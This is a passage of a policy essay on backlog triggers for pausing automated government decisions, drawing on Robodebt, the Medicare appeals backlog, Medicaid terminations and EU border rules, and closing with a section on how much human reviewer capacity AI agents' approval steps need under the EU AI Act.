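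Stopping wrong payments is more urgent, because the agency loses money every week it waits. HMRC expected to save £389 million over five years, or about £39 million every six months. It would have lost much less than that by waiting, since it could have continued at a low volume and recovered some of the overpayments later. But it would never have recovered the rest, and an agency shouldn't have to ignore strong cases against particular claimants while it tests the software. Staff can investigate those claimants individually, as Centrelink's officers did for years.

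## Pausing automation when the backlog grows

A programme can pass every stage gate and still overwhelm its reviewers later. A faulty update or a news story may double the contest rate within a month, or experienced reviewers may leave faster than the agency can replace them. A backlog trigger is for these situations.

An agency has to settle several details before launch. The rules below are only examples, because neither the Robodebt inquiries nor the main national rules on automated decisions set a numerical limit that an agency could copy.

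| Detail | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Weeks of work in hand, including challenges that people have yet to file |
| Upper limit | 13 weeks |
| Who acts | The head of the review team orders the pause, and only a minister can overrule it, with published reasons |
| What stops | New automated adverse decisions, while approvals continue |
| People already waiting | No debt collection, payments continue where possible, urgent cases first |
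| Lower limit for restarting | Eight weeks, at a volume the reviewers can handle |

A backlog limit set in weeks of work allows fewer cases when staff leave. A backlog of 4,641 cases is 13 weeks of work for 53 reviewers who decide 357 a week, but 17 weeks for 40 reviewers at the same speed. Thirteen weeks is close to the 90 days that American law allows for a Medicare hearing. An agency whose claimants depend on the disputed payments to live should choose a shorter limit.

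Stopping only debt collection would spare the people already in the queue, but the agency would keep sending letters and the queue would keep growing. Shutting down the whole system would also delay people whose claims the software could have approved, though that may be worth doing when a fault could affect approvals too. Otherwise, stopping new automated adverse decisions should be enough, and staff can still handle urgent ones by hand, such as cases with strong evidence of fraud.

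### Challenges that have yet to arrive

Suppose an agency of Robodebt's size has 53 reviewers who together can decide about 357 cases a week. If people contest its decisions four times as often as it forecast, 1,205 cases arrive each week and the backlog grows by 848. If the backlog starts at zero, it reaches 13 weeks of work in under six weeks.

The agency then stops issuing adverse decisions. But if people file challenges eight weeks after a decision, challenges keep arriving for another eight weeks. The backlog grows by a further 6,784 cases and peaks at about 32 weeks of work, almost two and a half times the limit.

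The trigger therefore has to count the challenges that earlier decisions will still produce:

weeks of work = (challenges waiting + challenges expected from decisions already issued) ÷ cases decided per week

How much this helps depends on how soon the agency knows the true contest rate. Here are three versions of the example, with weeks counted from the first decision:

| What the agency counts | When it pauses | Peak backlog |
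|---|---|---|
| Only challenges already filed | Week 14 | 32 weeks of work |
| Expected challenges too, after correcting its forecast when the first ones arrive | End of week 9 | 21 weeks of work |
| Expected challenges too, with the right contest rate from the start | Week 4 | 9 weeks of work |

The middle row is the most realistic, but it is still optimistic because real challenges would arrive over several weeks, so the true rate would take longer to show. The backlog still goes well past the limit because the agency had issued nine weeks of decisions before it learned that its forecast was wrong. To stay within 13 weeks, it would have had to start with about 10,900 interventions a week instead of 15,100, so a small first stage is necessary even with a trigger.

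The lower limit stops the agency from switching the system on and off every few days. If the agency restarted the system with a backlog of 12 weeks of work and returned to its original volume, it would issue decisions for about three days, pause for a week and repeat the cycle. If it restarted at eight weeks, it would run the system for about two weeks and pause for five, which is still erratic.

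It would do better to restart at a lower volume. At the higher contest rate, about 3,800 interventions a week would keep the 53 reviewers 85% busy. Eight weeks also suits the delay in this example, because reviewers would be finishing the old cases just as challenges to the new decisions began to arrive.

### Medicare paused the hearings, not the audits

In July 2013 the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals paused the assignment of appeals to judges, but not the audits that produced so many of them. Bricker's *Assignment of requests for administrative law judge hearings of denied Medicare claims* reports that the office expected to stop assigning most new cases for at least two years. Its 65 judges already had almost 357,000 appeals. Chief Judge Griswold insisted that this was not a moratorium, because hearings continued and a new case would get a judge when one became free, according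 to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, but the distinction made little difference to a hospital that had just filed an appeal.

McKnight's reports that Griswold exempted patients' appeals from the freeze. This was sensible because a patient may be paying for the disputed care herself.

The pause made the judges' caseloads more manageable but did not reduce the number of new appeals. The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals (2014) told Congress that its backlog had grown from 92,000 claims to over 460,000 in just under two years. In HME News' *Memo could be catalyst in audit battle*, Kim Brummett of AAHomecare, a trade group for equipment suppliers, argued that the government should stop auditing claims that would end up in a two-year backlog. Another industry group wanted the government to stop recovering money still under appeal. Suppliers had an obvious interest in fewer audits, but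 their requests were very close to a backlog trigger.

Griswold couldn't have granted this request, because another part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the audits. When one body issues decisions and another hears the appeals, the rule for pausing has to bind the body that issues decisions. The health secretary oversaw both the audits and the appeals, so a rule could have required the secretary to cut back the audits when the chief judge reported that the appeals queue had reached its limit.

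#### The hospitals' lawsuit

The American Hospital Association and three hospital operators sued in May 2014 for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a legal duty. District Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court in Washington revived it. According to Justia's *American Hospital Ass'n v. Burwell* (2016), the appeals court found that the law imposed a clear duty to meet the deadlines and that the hospitals could demand compliance. The court added that the secretary had wide discretion over the scope of the audits but none over the deadlines, so the audits might have to be scaled back.

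The appeals were hard to dismiss as frivolous. Tenney's *All Good Things (Including Agency Discretion) Must Come to an End* quotes the court as saying that the government's lawyer had conceded that 43% of appeals to judges succeeded.

In a similar case, summarised in Justia's *Cumberland Cnty. Hosp. v. Burwell* (2016), another appeals court disagreed, ruling that the law did not guarantee hospitals a hearing within 90 days. A hospital still waiting after 90 days could take its appeal to the next level of review, but it would give up its hearing before a judge.

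Back in Boasberg's court, the government asked for a delay until September 2017 to keep working on the problem. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2016) refused. By then an average appeal took 935 days, compared with 415 in fiscal 2014.

*American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (Boasberg, 2016) describes three remedies that the hospitals proposed. The department could offer settlements to broad groups of appellants, postpone repayment and interest for some appellants whose cases were overdue, and fine audit contractors when judges reversed too many of their findings.

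Boasberg preferred not to choose the department's methods. He ordered it to cut the backlog by 30% by the end of 2017, 60% by 2018 and 90% by 2019, and to eliminate the backlog by the end of 2020. The hospitals had also asked for an automatic win from January 2021 for anyone who had waited over a year without a hearing. Boasberg refused because he shared some of the government's concern that this would encourage weak appeals.

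#### The government's reply

The department argued that no lawful method could meet these targets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* (2017), changes to the audits would affect only future claims, not appeals already in the queue. The remaining option was mass settlements, but the law allowed Medicare to pay only claims that met its conditions, and judges were rejecting more than 70% of appeals.

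The government also expected a deadline to distort the settlements. If it offered every hospital a settlement based on the average success rate, hospitals with weak cases would accept and those with strong cases would hold out for more. Hospitals that knew the government had to settle could demand almost the full amount and would have a reason to file more appeals. The department reported that some were already waiting for better offers. It had a stake in the dispute, but the incentives it described were real.

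In August 2017 the appeals court overturned the timetable by two votes to one. Wilkins (2017), in *American Hospital Association v. Price*, held that a court can't order the impossible, and that Boasberg should have examined whether the department could comply lawfully. Wilkins doubted the government's claim that audits were no longer the biggest problem, because its figures came from a period when it had suspended most of the main audit programme to negotiate new contracts. Even during that suspension, the hearings office received at least 200,000 appeals a year and could decide only about 90,000.

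The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the government had not shown that compliance was impossible. She said the delay had left one hospital in Arkansas without the money to replace a failing roof over its surgery department and had led one in Vermont to cut 32 jobs.

Nobody intended the suspension of the audits as a backlog trigger, but it is the best available evidence of what stopping the source of cases can do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2018) reports that appeals from these audits fell from 273,407 in fiscal 2014 to 13,782 in fiscal 2017. Tighter contract terms caused some of the fall. Even so, the office received 35,812 more appeals than it closed in 2017, and it would have fallen behind by 22,030 even if the audits had produced none.

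The government was right that ending the audits in 2017 couldn't have cleared the backlog, but these figures don't show what a pause five years earlier would have achieved. In fiscal year 2012, the office could handle about 16,250 appeals in 13 weeks. Its backlog grew by more than three times that number that year, before the largest waves of audit appeals arrived. The department could also have anticipated those waves, because every appeal had to pass through two earlier levels of review, each with a 60-day time limit.

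The hospitals also proposed fining contractors, but the government considered such fines illegal and noted that contractors already earned nothing from findings reversed on appeal. Its new contracts instead required contractors to keep their overturn rate below 10% at the first level of appeal. This was a demanding target, since hospitals and other providers had won 57% of audit cases at that level in 2015. Such a limit is a useful addition to a backlog trigger because it can catch bad decisions even when reviewers are keeping up.

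Settlements also had limits. One programme had resolved about 380,000 appeals over short hospital stays, but these all involved much the same question. Providers facing Justice Department investigations accounted for about 219,000 of the remaining appeals, or 41% of the backlog, and Medicare generally didn't settle with such providers.

#### How the backlog ended

The hospitals then asked for measures without deadlines, including limits on audits and more settlements. AONL (2018), an association of nurse leaders, reports that the hospitals thought these measures together would make a "non-trivial dent" in the backlog. In August 2018, however, the department told the court that new funding from Congress should let it clear the backlog by fiscal 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Reducing the Medicare appeals backlog*. This made it hard for the department to keep arguing that a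 deadline was impossible.

In November Boasberg set a new timetable. The department had to reduce its projected backlog of 426,594 appeals by 19% by the end of fiscal 2019, 49% by 2020 and 75% by 2021, and eliminate it by the end of fiscal 2022 (American Hospital Association, 2018). The government did not appeal (American Hospital Association, 2019).

HHS came close to meeting the final deadline. In September 2022 the American Hospital Association put the backlog at 19,802 appeals, and the court later gave HHS until 31 March 2023 to complete a 98% reduction. The American Hospital Association and HHS's *Joint Status Report* (2023) lists 663 overdue appeals on that date, a 99.84% reduction. HHS asked the court to lift the order, and Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog* describes the long legal fight as over.

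Fewer new appeals and the settlements must also have done much to reduce the backlog, though the published totals don't show how much each contributed. Congress had paid for 170 judges' teams, up from 92, and at the earlier rate of output they could have decided about 163,000 appeals a year. If appeals had kept arriving at the rate the government projected for 2018, the teams would have needed about ten years to clear the backlog. But by early 2023 the office was receiving only about 42,000 appeals a year.

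Fifty-eight of the last 663 cases were bundles of 30 or more claims, and a bundle can contain thousands. A trigger that counts each bundle as one case could badly understate the backlog, so an agency that receives bundles should measure its backlog in hours of work.

### Pauses at European borders and in Medicaid

Governments have sometimes stopped an automated process partway through. The law that phased in the EU's Entry/Exit System let countries suspend it temporarily at a border post when waiting times became excessive, but did not define "excessive" in minutes. A queue would also be the trigger for a benefits agency, but a backlog of reviews is much easier to overlook than a line of people at a border post, where guards could act quickly because they saw who was affected.

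An older rule in the Schengen Borders Code, which governs checks at the EU's external borders, lets guards relax their checks when unforeseen events make waits excessive, but only after they have exhausted their options for staff, facilities and organisation. A similar condition is worth adopting because it would stop an agency from using repeated pauses as a cheap alternative to hiring reviewers. However, a benefits agency should pause first and look for staff afterwards, since recruitment can take months.

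The American pause in Medicaid terminations in 2023 came closer to stopping adverse decisions. States can renew coverage automatically when their own data show that someone still qualifies. Many state systems made this check for whole households instead of for each person. Children can qualify at a higher family income than their parents, so a state might have enough information to renew a son's coverage but not his mother's. If she didn't return a form, both could lose coverage.

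In August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told states to look for this error. It counted about 30 states that had made the error and nearly half a million people, many of them children, who would keep or regain their coverage. Those states had to stop ending affected people's coverage over missing paperwork, restore the coverage they had wrongly ended, and correct the process before resuming.

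Under a law from the previous December, the federal agency could order a state to suspend terminations for missing paperwork and fine it up to $100,000 a day if it failed to correct its violations. The trigger was a known error rather than a backlog, much as the Senate committee called for a halt to Robodebt because it was unfair. These cases might never have formed a long review queue, because many parents wouldn't have known the state had made a mistake. An agency therefore needs a separate rule that stops adverse decisions when it finds a serious fault, however short its queue is.

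HMRC's Child Benefit exercise is a more direct precedent for using a pause to reduce a backlog. After HMRC stopped adding new enquiries, the number of open ones fell by almost a third in two weeks, though this was partly due to the payroll check and the telephone route.

### A cap on review time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a different limit, in which each institution caps the total time its reviewers spend on cases in a given period, for example at 100 hours a week. Reviewers would carry unfinished cases over to the next week instead of rushing them. The institution would set the cap by studying how error rates rise with workload, and check it by planting errors.

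The proposal is for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where AI lets outsiders submit far more material than before. Submissions that were unusually long or exceeded the submitter's allowance would go through a slower route, where a person with a verified identity would have to spend time waiting for each one. This would make it harder for a rich company to buy its way through.

Reviewers never work longer than the cap, so they do not need to skimp on each case. But Naito shows that the cap alone does not limit the backlog. In the Robodebt-sized example, about 4,820 hours of work would arrive each week, but reviewers would have only 1,430 hours to do it. Every review could still take the full four hours, but people would wait longer and longer for one.

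To keep the backlog within bounds, the institution must also limit what it accepts. If submissions keep growing by a steady percentage each year, the share it can accept has to shrink towards zero. Naito acknowledges this and describes the whole design as a way to gain time. In a simulation based on assumed growth rates, work exceeded capacity a median of three years later under this design than when the institution only added capacity.

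Unlike a patent office, a benefits agency can reduce its review work by issuing fewer adverse decisions, because those decisions create most of that work. Making a parent who has lost Child Benefit wait for a place in the review queue would put the burden on the wrong person. The cap on hours is still useful to the agency, because it keeps reviews thorough while a backlog trigger reduces the number of new cases.

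Limits on applicants can also face legal challenges. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting the number of claims an applicant could include as of right. It withdrew the rule two years later, after a court challenge.

### Objections to a pause

Some agencies have a legal duty to keep a programme running. In the Medicare case, the government argued that Congress had ordered it to run the audit programme, and the hospitals accepted that the programme had to exist. But the department could still decide much of its scope. An agency can usually slow discretionary work, such as rechecking old payments, more easily than it can stop deciding new claims.

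New claims are harder to pause fairly. If the agency approves some by computer and holds back every refusal, claimants with doubtful cases get neither money nor a decision they can challenge. Staff would have to decide these claims by hand, or the agency could make provisional payments while people wait, and both options cost money. A legislature could avoid much of the legal uncertainty by writing the trigger for a pause and these exceptions into the law that permits the automation.

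Ministers will probably find lost revenue the most persuasive objection to a pause. The U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Medicare's recovery audits returned $1.6 billion in fiscal 2014 and only $141 million in 2015. But at roughly $1,140 per appeal, hearing all 273,407 of the audit appeals from 2014 would have cost about $312 million. Even at twice that cost, the government could have paid for the hearings and kept most of the money it recovered. The revenue at stake is therefore a better reason to hire judges early than to let appeals pile up.

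Protecting people while they wait also costs the government money. The government estimated that Medicare collected about $168 million a year in principal and interest after the second level of appeal. It argued that postponing collection would give appellants an interest-free loan, and so encourage them to appeal. That is a fair concern about large companies, whose finance departments can calculate what a delay is worth. Some people with benefit debts would also appeal to delay payment, so the agency's forecast should allow for a higher contest rate. But for someone who needs the money for rent, the harm from collecting a wrong debt is usually worse than the government's loss from waiting.

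A trigger for pausing automation could give people a reason to flood the agency with challenges. If a few companies could halt an audit programme by filing thousands of appeals, some would surely try. In fiscal 2015, five appellants filed over 40% of Medicare's appeals. When many appeals raise the same point, the agency could decide one representative case first. It could also keep auditing the few companies that file most of the appeals. It should be more cautious about discounting similar challenges from individuals, because a software fault would produce those too.

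Managers may also be tempted to get below the limit by refusing challenges quickly. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. A hurried benefits reviewer may instead find it easier to refuse the challenge and leave the original decision in place. According to figures in Henderson's dissent, the share of Medicare appeals that ended in a fully favourable decision fell from 53% in fiscal 2012 to 26% in fiscal 2016. The mix of cases changed over those years, so this doesn't prove that judges were rushing, but an agency that saw such a fall after introducing a trigger would need to investigate it.

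To make this kind of manipulation harder, the agency should count every challenge from the day it arrives. A measure based on cases assigned to judges would have missed most of the appeals that Medicare put on hold in 2013. If 53 reviewers who normally decide 357 cases a week suddenly decide 700, the agency could also count only 357 as closed until a second reviewer has rechecked a random sample of the rest.

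## Why agencies expanded without review capacity

Before it launched Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had results from a pilot and a warning from the Ombudsman's office that online services lead to more contacts, so it could have estimated how many people would call or ask for a review. The inquiries explain in several ways why it went ahead anyway, and the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If officials overlooked the calls, they needed a better forecast, but if they saw the problem and hid it, someone outside the department needed to check their figures.

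### Savings promised in advance

In 2015 the department estimated that Robodebt would save A$1.2 billion. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the costings assumed that averaged income would automatically fill the gap whenever someone failed to respond. The budget proposal included about 867,000 interventions over three years, but staff could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, so they would have needed about 29 years. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for this work, had told another official in January 2015 that the department didn't have enough staff to do it manually.

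Suppose a manual investigation takes eight hours and an officer costs A$100,000 a year (both figures are guesses). On the earlier assumptions about working hours and utilisation, 867,000 investigations would take about 5,800 years of staff time and cost A$580 million, almost half the promised savings. Even if people asked for reviews four times as often as in the pilot, reviewing decisions and answering calls would take about 355 years of staff time and cost A$36 million, or 3% of the savings.

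The savings target is therefore a good explanation of why the department took officers out of the process, but a weaker one of why it assigned too few people to answer the telephones. Reviewers could still have threatened the target by cancelling debts. Cancelling half the contested debts in this example, at the pilot's average of A$2,546, would have lost the government another A$88 million.

A budget target also makes it harder to slow down. Karen Harfield, who took over customer compliance at the department in early 2016, told the Royal Commission that some senior staff resisted overhauling the scheme because the planned budget targets required more interventions, as The New Daily's *Department bosses to face robodebt inquiry* reports. If the A$1.2 billion had been due evenly over three years, a six-month pause would have left a A$200 million gap in the budget. Assuming the debts were valid,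 collecting the whole amount six months late would have cost only about A$24 million at 4% interest, so a pause would have looked about eight times as expensive as it really was to officials who had to meet the target.

Harfield's testimony is the most direct evidence that targets discouraged changes. However, as a senior manager of the scheme, she had some reason to emphasise the pressures on her, and she was describing resistance to an overhaul rather than a refusal to hire reviewers. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) similarly concludes from the Royal Commission's hearings and report that senior officials accepted ministers' budgetary urgency uncritically and planned too hastily, and so failed to deliver what the ministers wanted. The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from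 381,000 people. The government later had to refund money recovered this way.

Michigan's unemployment agency laid off fraud investigators around the time it launched MiDAS. The timing fits a plan to save on staff, but it doesn't by itself show why the agency made the cuts.

### Who pays for the appeals

An agency or contractor that doesn't pay for appeals has less reason to avoid causing them. Medicare's recovery auditors had an especially strong incentive to find errors. The Senate Finance Committee's *Audit & Appeals Fairness, Integrity, and Reforms in Medicare Act of 2015* (2015), a report on a bill to reform the appeals system, explains that the auditors received 9% to 12.5% of the improper payments they corrected. Medicare paid its other contractors fixed amounts based on their costs.

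On a $10,000 hospital bill, a recovery auditor would earn between $900 and $1,250. If the hospital took its appeal to a judge, the hearings office would spend about $1,140, its average per case in 2014. The office paid for this from its own budget, not from the auditor's fee.

Auditors lost their fee if an appeal succeeded, but hospitals and other providers challenged only 6.7% of findings in 2011. If an auditor makes 100 wrong findings of $10,000 each and hospitals successfully appeal seven, the auditor still earns $116,250 from the other 93 at a 12.5% fee. A real auditor would probably lose more, since hospitals are more likely to appeal findings they think are wrong. Even so, losing the fee is a weak deterrent when most findings go unchallenged.

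The fees are documented, but how much they added to the backlog is an inference. The Senate Finance Committee linked the growth in audits to the growth in appeals, but it had no comparison with similar audits done for a fixed fee. The hearings office's other work also grew more than sixfold between fiscal 2009 and 2014, so the fees can't be the whole explanation.

The committee's bill, which never became law, would have given the office an extra $125 million a year from Medicare's trust funds. Money recovered by the auditors went back to Medicare, so the programme that gained from the audits would also have paid for more of the appeals. By December 2015 the office was taking 20 to 24 weeks just to register a new appeal.

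Separate budgets may help to explain why nobody planned properly for Robodebt's effect on the tribunal. They can't explain the shortage of telephone staff, because the Department of Human Services ran its own helpline, and it also employed its own internal reviewers. It is plausible that officials cared less about appeals because another body would pay for them, but this is inferred from their incentives, not from anything they are known to have said.

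### What the risk plan missed

Glenn examined the department's risk management plan, dated August 2015, eleven months before the first online cases. The department listed insufficient resources as a risk, but not the extra demand from people who couldn't use the website. It also left out the likely consequences of a shortage, such as worse service and damage to its reputation. The harm it recorded from poor communication with outside organisations was that the programme might not achieve its savings.

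The department did foresee that its staff might not support the change and that the media might misrepresent it. Glenn thought it should also have planned for more calls to its general and compliance lines, and for anxiety or even crisis among the people it contacted. He also saw a risk that the public would lose confidence in all of the department's debts. This could have been damaging, because only about 8% of the people who received debt notices in 2016 got them through Robodebt.

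These gaps are well documented, but the reason for them is less certain. Officials probably thought of the website as a replacement for staff and did not expect people to need much help with it. A deliberate decision to do without telephone staff seems less likely, because they were cheap compared with the expected savings. In September 2016 officials told front-line staff that the online channel was the preferred method. Many of the customer records that Glenn's office examined contained a note to refer callers to their online account, which was little help to anyone calling because the website had confused them.

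More testing would probably have exposed this mistake. In February 2017, after months of complaints, the department tested a redesigned system with 26 people and collected feedback from help desk staff. It also worked with the government's Digital Transformation Agency, whose predecessor it had not consulted about the original design. Glenn found that the new version was easier to use.

A test with 26 people is too small to forecast the number of calls. If ten of them needed help, the 95% interval for the share of people needing help would run from about 22% to 57%. But a test of that size can show that people don't understand a screen or can't find the telephone number. The department could have run several such tests before it sent out hundreds of thousands of letters.

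### Unwelcome advice

In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption body first decided not to investigate. It reconsidered after its inspector found that the head of the organisation had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour, who had no such conflict, then led an investigation and heard 39 witnesses in private. She published her findings in March 2026:

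| Person | Position at the time | Corrupt conduct? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Department of Human Services | Yes | Told the Department of Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew it would |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Department of Social Services | Yes | Misled the Ombudsman about legal advice and about supposed changes to the scheme |
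| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Department of Social Services | No | Helped to settle a misleading reply to the Ombudsman, but Kilgour was not persuaded that she knew it was wrong |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Department of Human Services | No | Misstated the law in 2018, but believed what other departmental lawyers had told her |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Department of Human Services | No | Too little evidence that she stopped a request for outside legal advice, and someone else probably cancelled a consultants' report |
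| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | No | Relied on departmental assurances that the scheme needed no new law |

Withnell's case is the most closely connected to staffing. In February 2015 the Department of Social Services insisted that the way officials assessed income could not change without a new law. The next day, Withnell told two of its officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, and he changed the budget proposal to match. But the costings still depended on averaging. He later accepted that removing averaging would have made the scheme much more expensive to run, depending on how much of the work people did online.

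If Withnell had told the truth, the government would have had to choose between hiring many more staff, running a much smaller programme, and using a method that the other department's lawyers had warned might be unlawful. His assurance hid that choice. Kilgour was not satisfied that Withnell also intended to mislead the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme, because by then Withnell might have come to believe that the scheme needed no new law.

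Kilgour thought that pressure from Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at the Department of Human Services, had worn Withnell down. Several witnesses said Golightly bullied her staff, few of whom were willing to bring her bad news. She died before the Royal Commission began, so she couldn't answer them. Other witnesses called her honest, and Kilgour thought it more likely that Withnell had acted alone than that Golightly had told him to deceive anyone.

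The officials' reason for wanting to avoid a new law is also uncertain. Morrison told the Royal Commission that the government strongly wanted to balance the budget and faced a hostile Senate. Kilgour accepted his evidence that he never asked officials to find a way around legislation. She thought their reluctance more likely came from a general belief among senior public servants that a proposal was less likely to go ahead if it needed the Senate's approval.

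#### The Ombudsman's investigation

In 2017 the Ombudsman asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. Kilgour concluded that Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. In the second reply, Wilson let the department suggest that the advice concerned a different proposal and that the Department of Human Services had since adjusted the scheme. Kilgour thought Wilson feared censure for letting the scheme go ahead without properly resolving the legal doubts.

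But in a draft appendix, the Ombudsman's own lawyers had described how averaging worked and concluded that the law did not authorise it. Somebody removed the appendix before Glenn's report came out, and Kilgour does not explain why. The misleading replies therefore can't fully explain why the published report contained no warning about the scheme's legality.

Lawyers at the Department of Human Services had also considered seeking outside advice in January 2017. Kilgour thinks the most likely reason they didn't get it is that Golightly decided not to "scare the horses". The next month the department hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme's processes, but it never received PwC's final written report. Kilgour concluded that Golightly had probably cancelled the report for fear that it would become public. PwC had presented much the same criticisms in slides to the responsible minister,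 Alan Tudge, in May 2017. The public did not see the slides, and the scheme ran for another two years although the government knew about the problems.

#### Mistakes and lies

Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made during her investigation. She agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms, but stressed that even serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. Two officials who developed the scheme sincerely believed that averaging income when people didn't reply was no different from the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Kilgour found widespread ignorance of social security law in their branch.

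Harfield's evidence shows how an official could pass on a false statement without necessarily lying. By about September 2016 she knew the scheme was applying averaging to more people than intended, and she discussed its problems with "maybe a dozen or more" directors. Yet she also told a superior by email that averaging was only a last resort. At the Royal Commission she accepted that this was wrong, and said others had described the process to her that way.

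Strong evidence shows that officials withheld legal advice and that many feared giving bad news, but much less of the evidence concerns reviewers. Mulgan describes a culture in which managers discouraged staff from reporting problems they saw in their own work, and used complaints to defend the scheme instead of learning from them. Email evidence to the Royal Commission also showed staff taking people's silence as satisfaction. In such a department, a manager who received a forecast of 60,000 reviews might well not have passed it on, but this is an inference.

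### No legal condition for launch

A department could lawfully start a large automated programme without showing that it had enough reviewers, because none of the main national rules on automated decisions required such evidence. It is less clear whether a requirement would have stopped Robodebt, since the department running it was already breaking the law on how to assess income.

The 2015 budget proposal included a checklist on which officials stated that the scheme did not need new legislation. They could have ticked a box for review capacity just as easily. Kilgour argues that the most effective way to prevent a repeat would be to require a written opinion from an independent legal adviser with every budget measure of this kind. An equivalent for review capacity would be a staffing forecast checked by an auditor or the tribunal.

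Ministers would need to see that forecast before they counted the savings. Once a government has budgeted for A$1.2 billion in savings, anyone who asks for a smaller launch or more staff is also asking for money to cover the shortfall.

The number of Medicare audits grew out of proportion to the number of judges, despite a legal deadline for deciding appeals. The deadline let hospitals sue, which eventually helped force a solution, but by then many hospitals had waited years for their money.

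### In the agencies' defence

The Department of Human Services prepared more than its critics sometimes suggest. It recruited new staff, moved existing staff from other areas to support the launch, and postponed full automation by about two months. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it also paused the online system in January 2017 to fix some of its problems. Among other changes early that year, the department sent more of the complicated cases to staff.

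Glenn acknowledged that many risks are easier to identify with hindsight. This is a fair defence of some mistakes, such as not predicting exactly which screens would confuse people, but not of underestimating the number of calls, since 40% of people in the pilot had made contact after the first letter.

Doing nothing would also have let some debts grow. Before Robodebt, the department left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined, and some of these were real overpayments. A person overpaid A$50 a fortnight for three years owes A$3,900, but would owe only about A$200 if the error were found after two months. This is a good argument for checking recent payments quickly, but a weaker one for Robodebt, which went back to 2010-11 and covered many payments that had long since ended.

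US government auditors estimated that Medicare paid about 10% of its $603 billion in fiscal 2014 improperly, according to the Senate Finance Committee. The government had good reason to act on errors of that size. But missing or inadequate paperwork accounted for almost 57% of improper payments in 2013, and some of that money presumably paid for treatment that patients needed. Auditors who pursue such payments can expect many appeals from hospitals that later find the documents.

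The Australian government chose Robodebt as a budget measure and could have chosen a smaller one. The managers of US Medicare had less freedom, because a 2002 law required the federal health department to identify programmes at risk of significant improper payments, and Congress had separately ordered the recovery audits. The department could have cut back the audits, but it needed money from Congress to hire more judges.

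## Human oversight of AI systems used at scale

Many organisations now use *AI agents*, programs built on a language model that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a database. A common safeguard is an approval step, in which the agent stops before a risky action and waits for a person to allow it. The people who approve these actions have limited hours, so a company that lets AI run its computer systems can run short of reviewers, just as a benefits agency that automates refusals can.

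Naito defines their workload as the number of outputs multiplied by the time a person needs to review each one. Both can grow. Suppose agents send 1,000 requests a week that take six minutes each, so the reviewers need 100 hours and have 150. If the number of requests doubles every year, each request takes 10% longer to check, and the organisation increases its reviewers' hours by 20% a year, then

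years until reviewers run out of time = ln(150 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(2 × 1.1 ÷ 1.2) = 0.67

That is eight months, and starting with 300 hours would extend it to just under 22. Hiring ahead of demand therefore gives the organisation more time, but at these growth rates it eventually has to slow the agents down.

Errors can also repeat across cases, as they did under Robodebt. An agent given a wrong instruction about refunds will make the same mistake in every refund it proposes, and a reviewer who approves the first will probably approve the rest.

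Human approval can become routine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in the results but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that, beyond a certain point, sending more requests for approval made the system less safe. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires.

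Some safeguards for public decisions depend on somebody being able to complain. If a computer refuses a benefit, the claimant gets a letter and can appeal. If an agent weakens a security setting or adds a faulty line to a program, there may be no identifiable person to contest it. The organisation then has no contest or overturn rates to monitor, so it has to find the errors itself by examining random samples of what the agents did and planting errors in the work that reviewers check.

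Harm can also occur before any queue forms. An agent that makes 2,000 changes an hour will have made 12,000 by the time a reviewer looks at the first one six hours later. If 1% of them are harmful, 120 have already done damage that a backlog trigger would not have prevented. Irreversible actions therefore need approval first. A long approval queue is less dangerous because the agent waits, although the delay may cause problems too.

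### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its most detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include many that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware that they may trust the system too much. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

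The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires deployers to have enough overseers. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Only Article 14 gives a number, and only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm each identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This works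 as a staffing rule because it applies to every identification. A deployer with 600 matches a day, each needing two five-minute checks, needs 100 hours of staff time a day or has to leave some matches unused.

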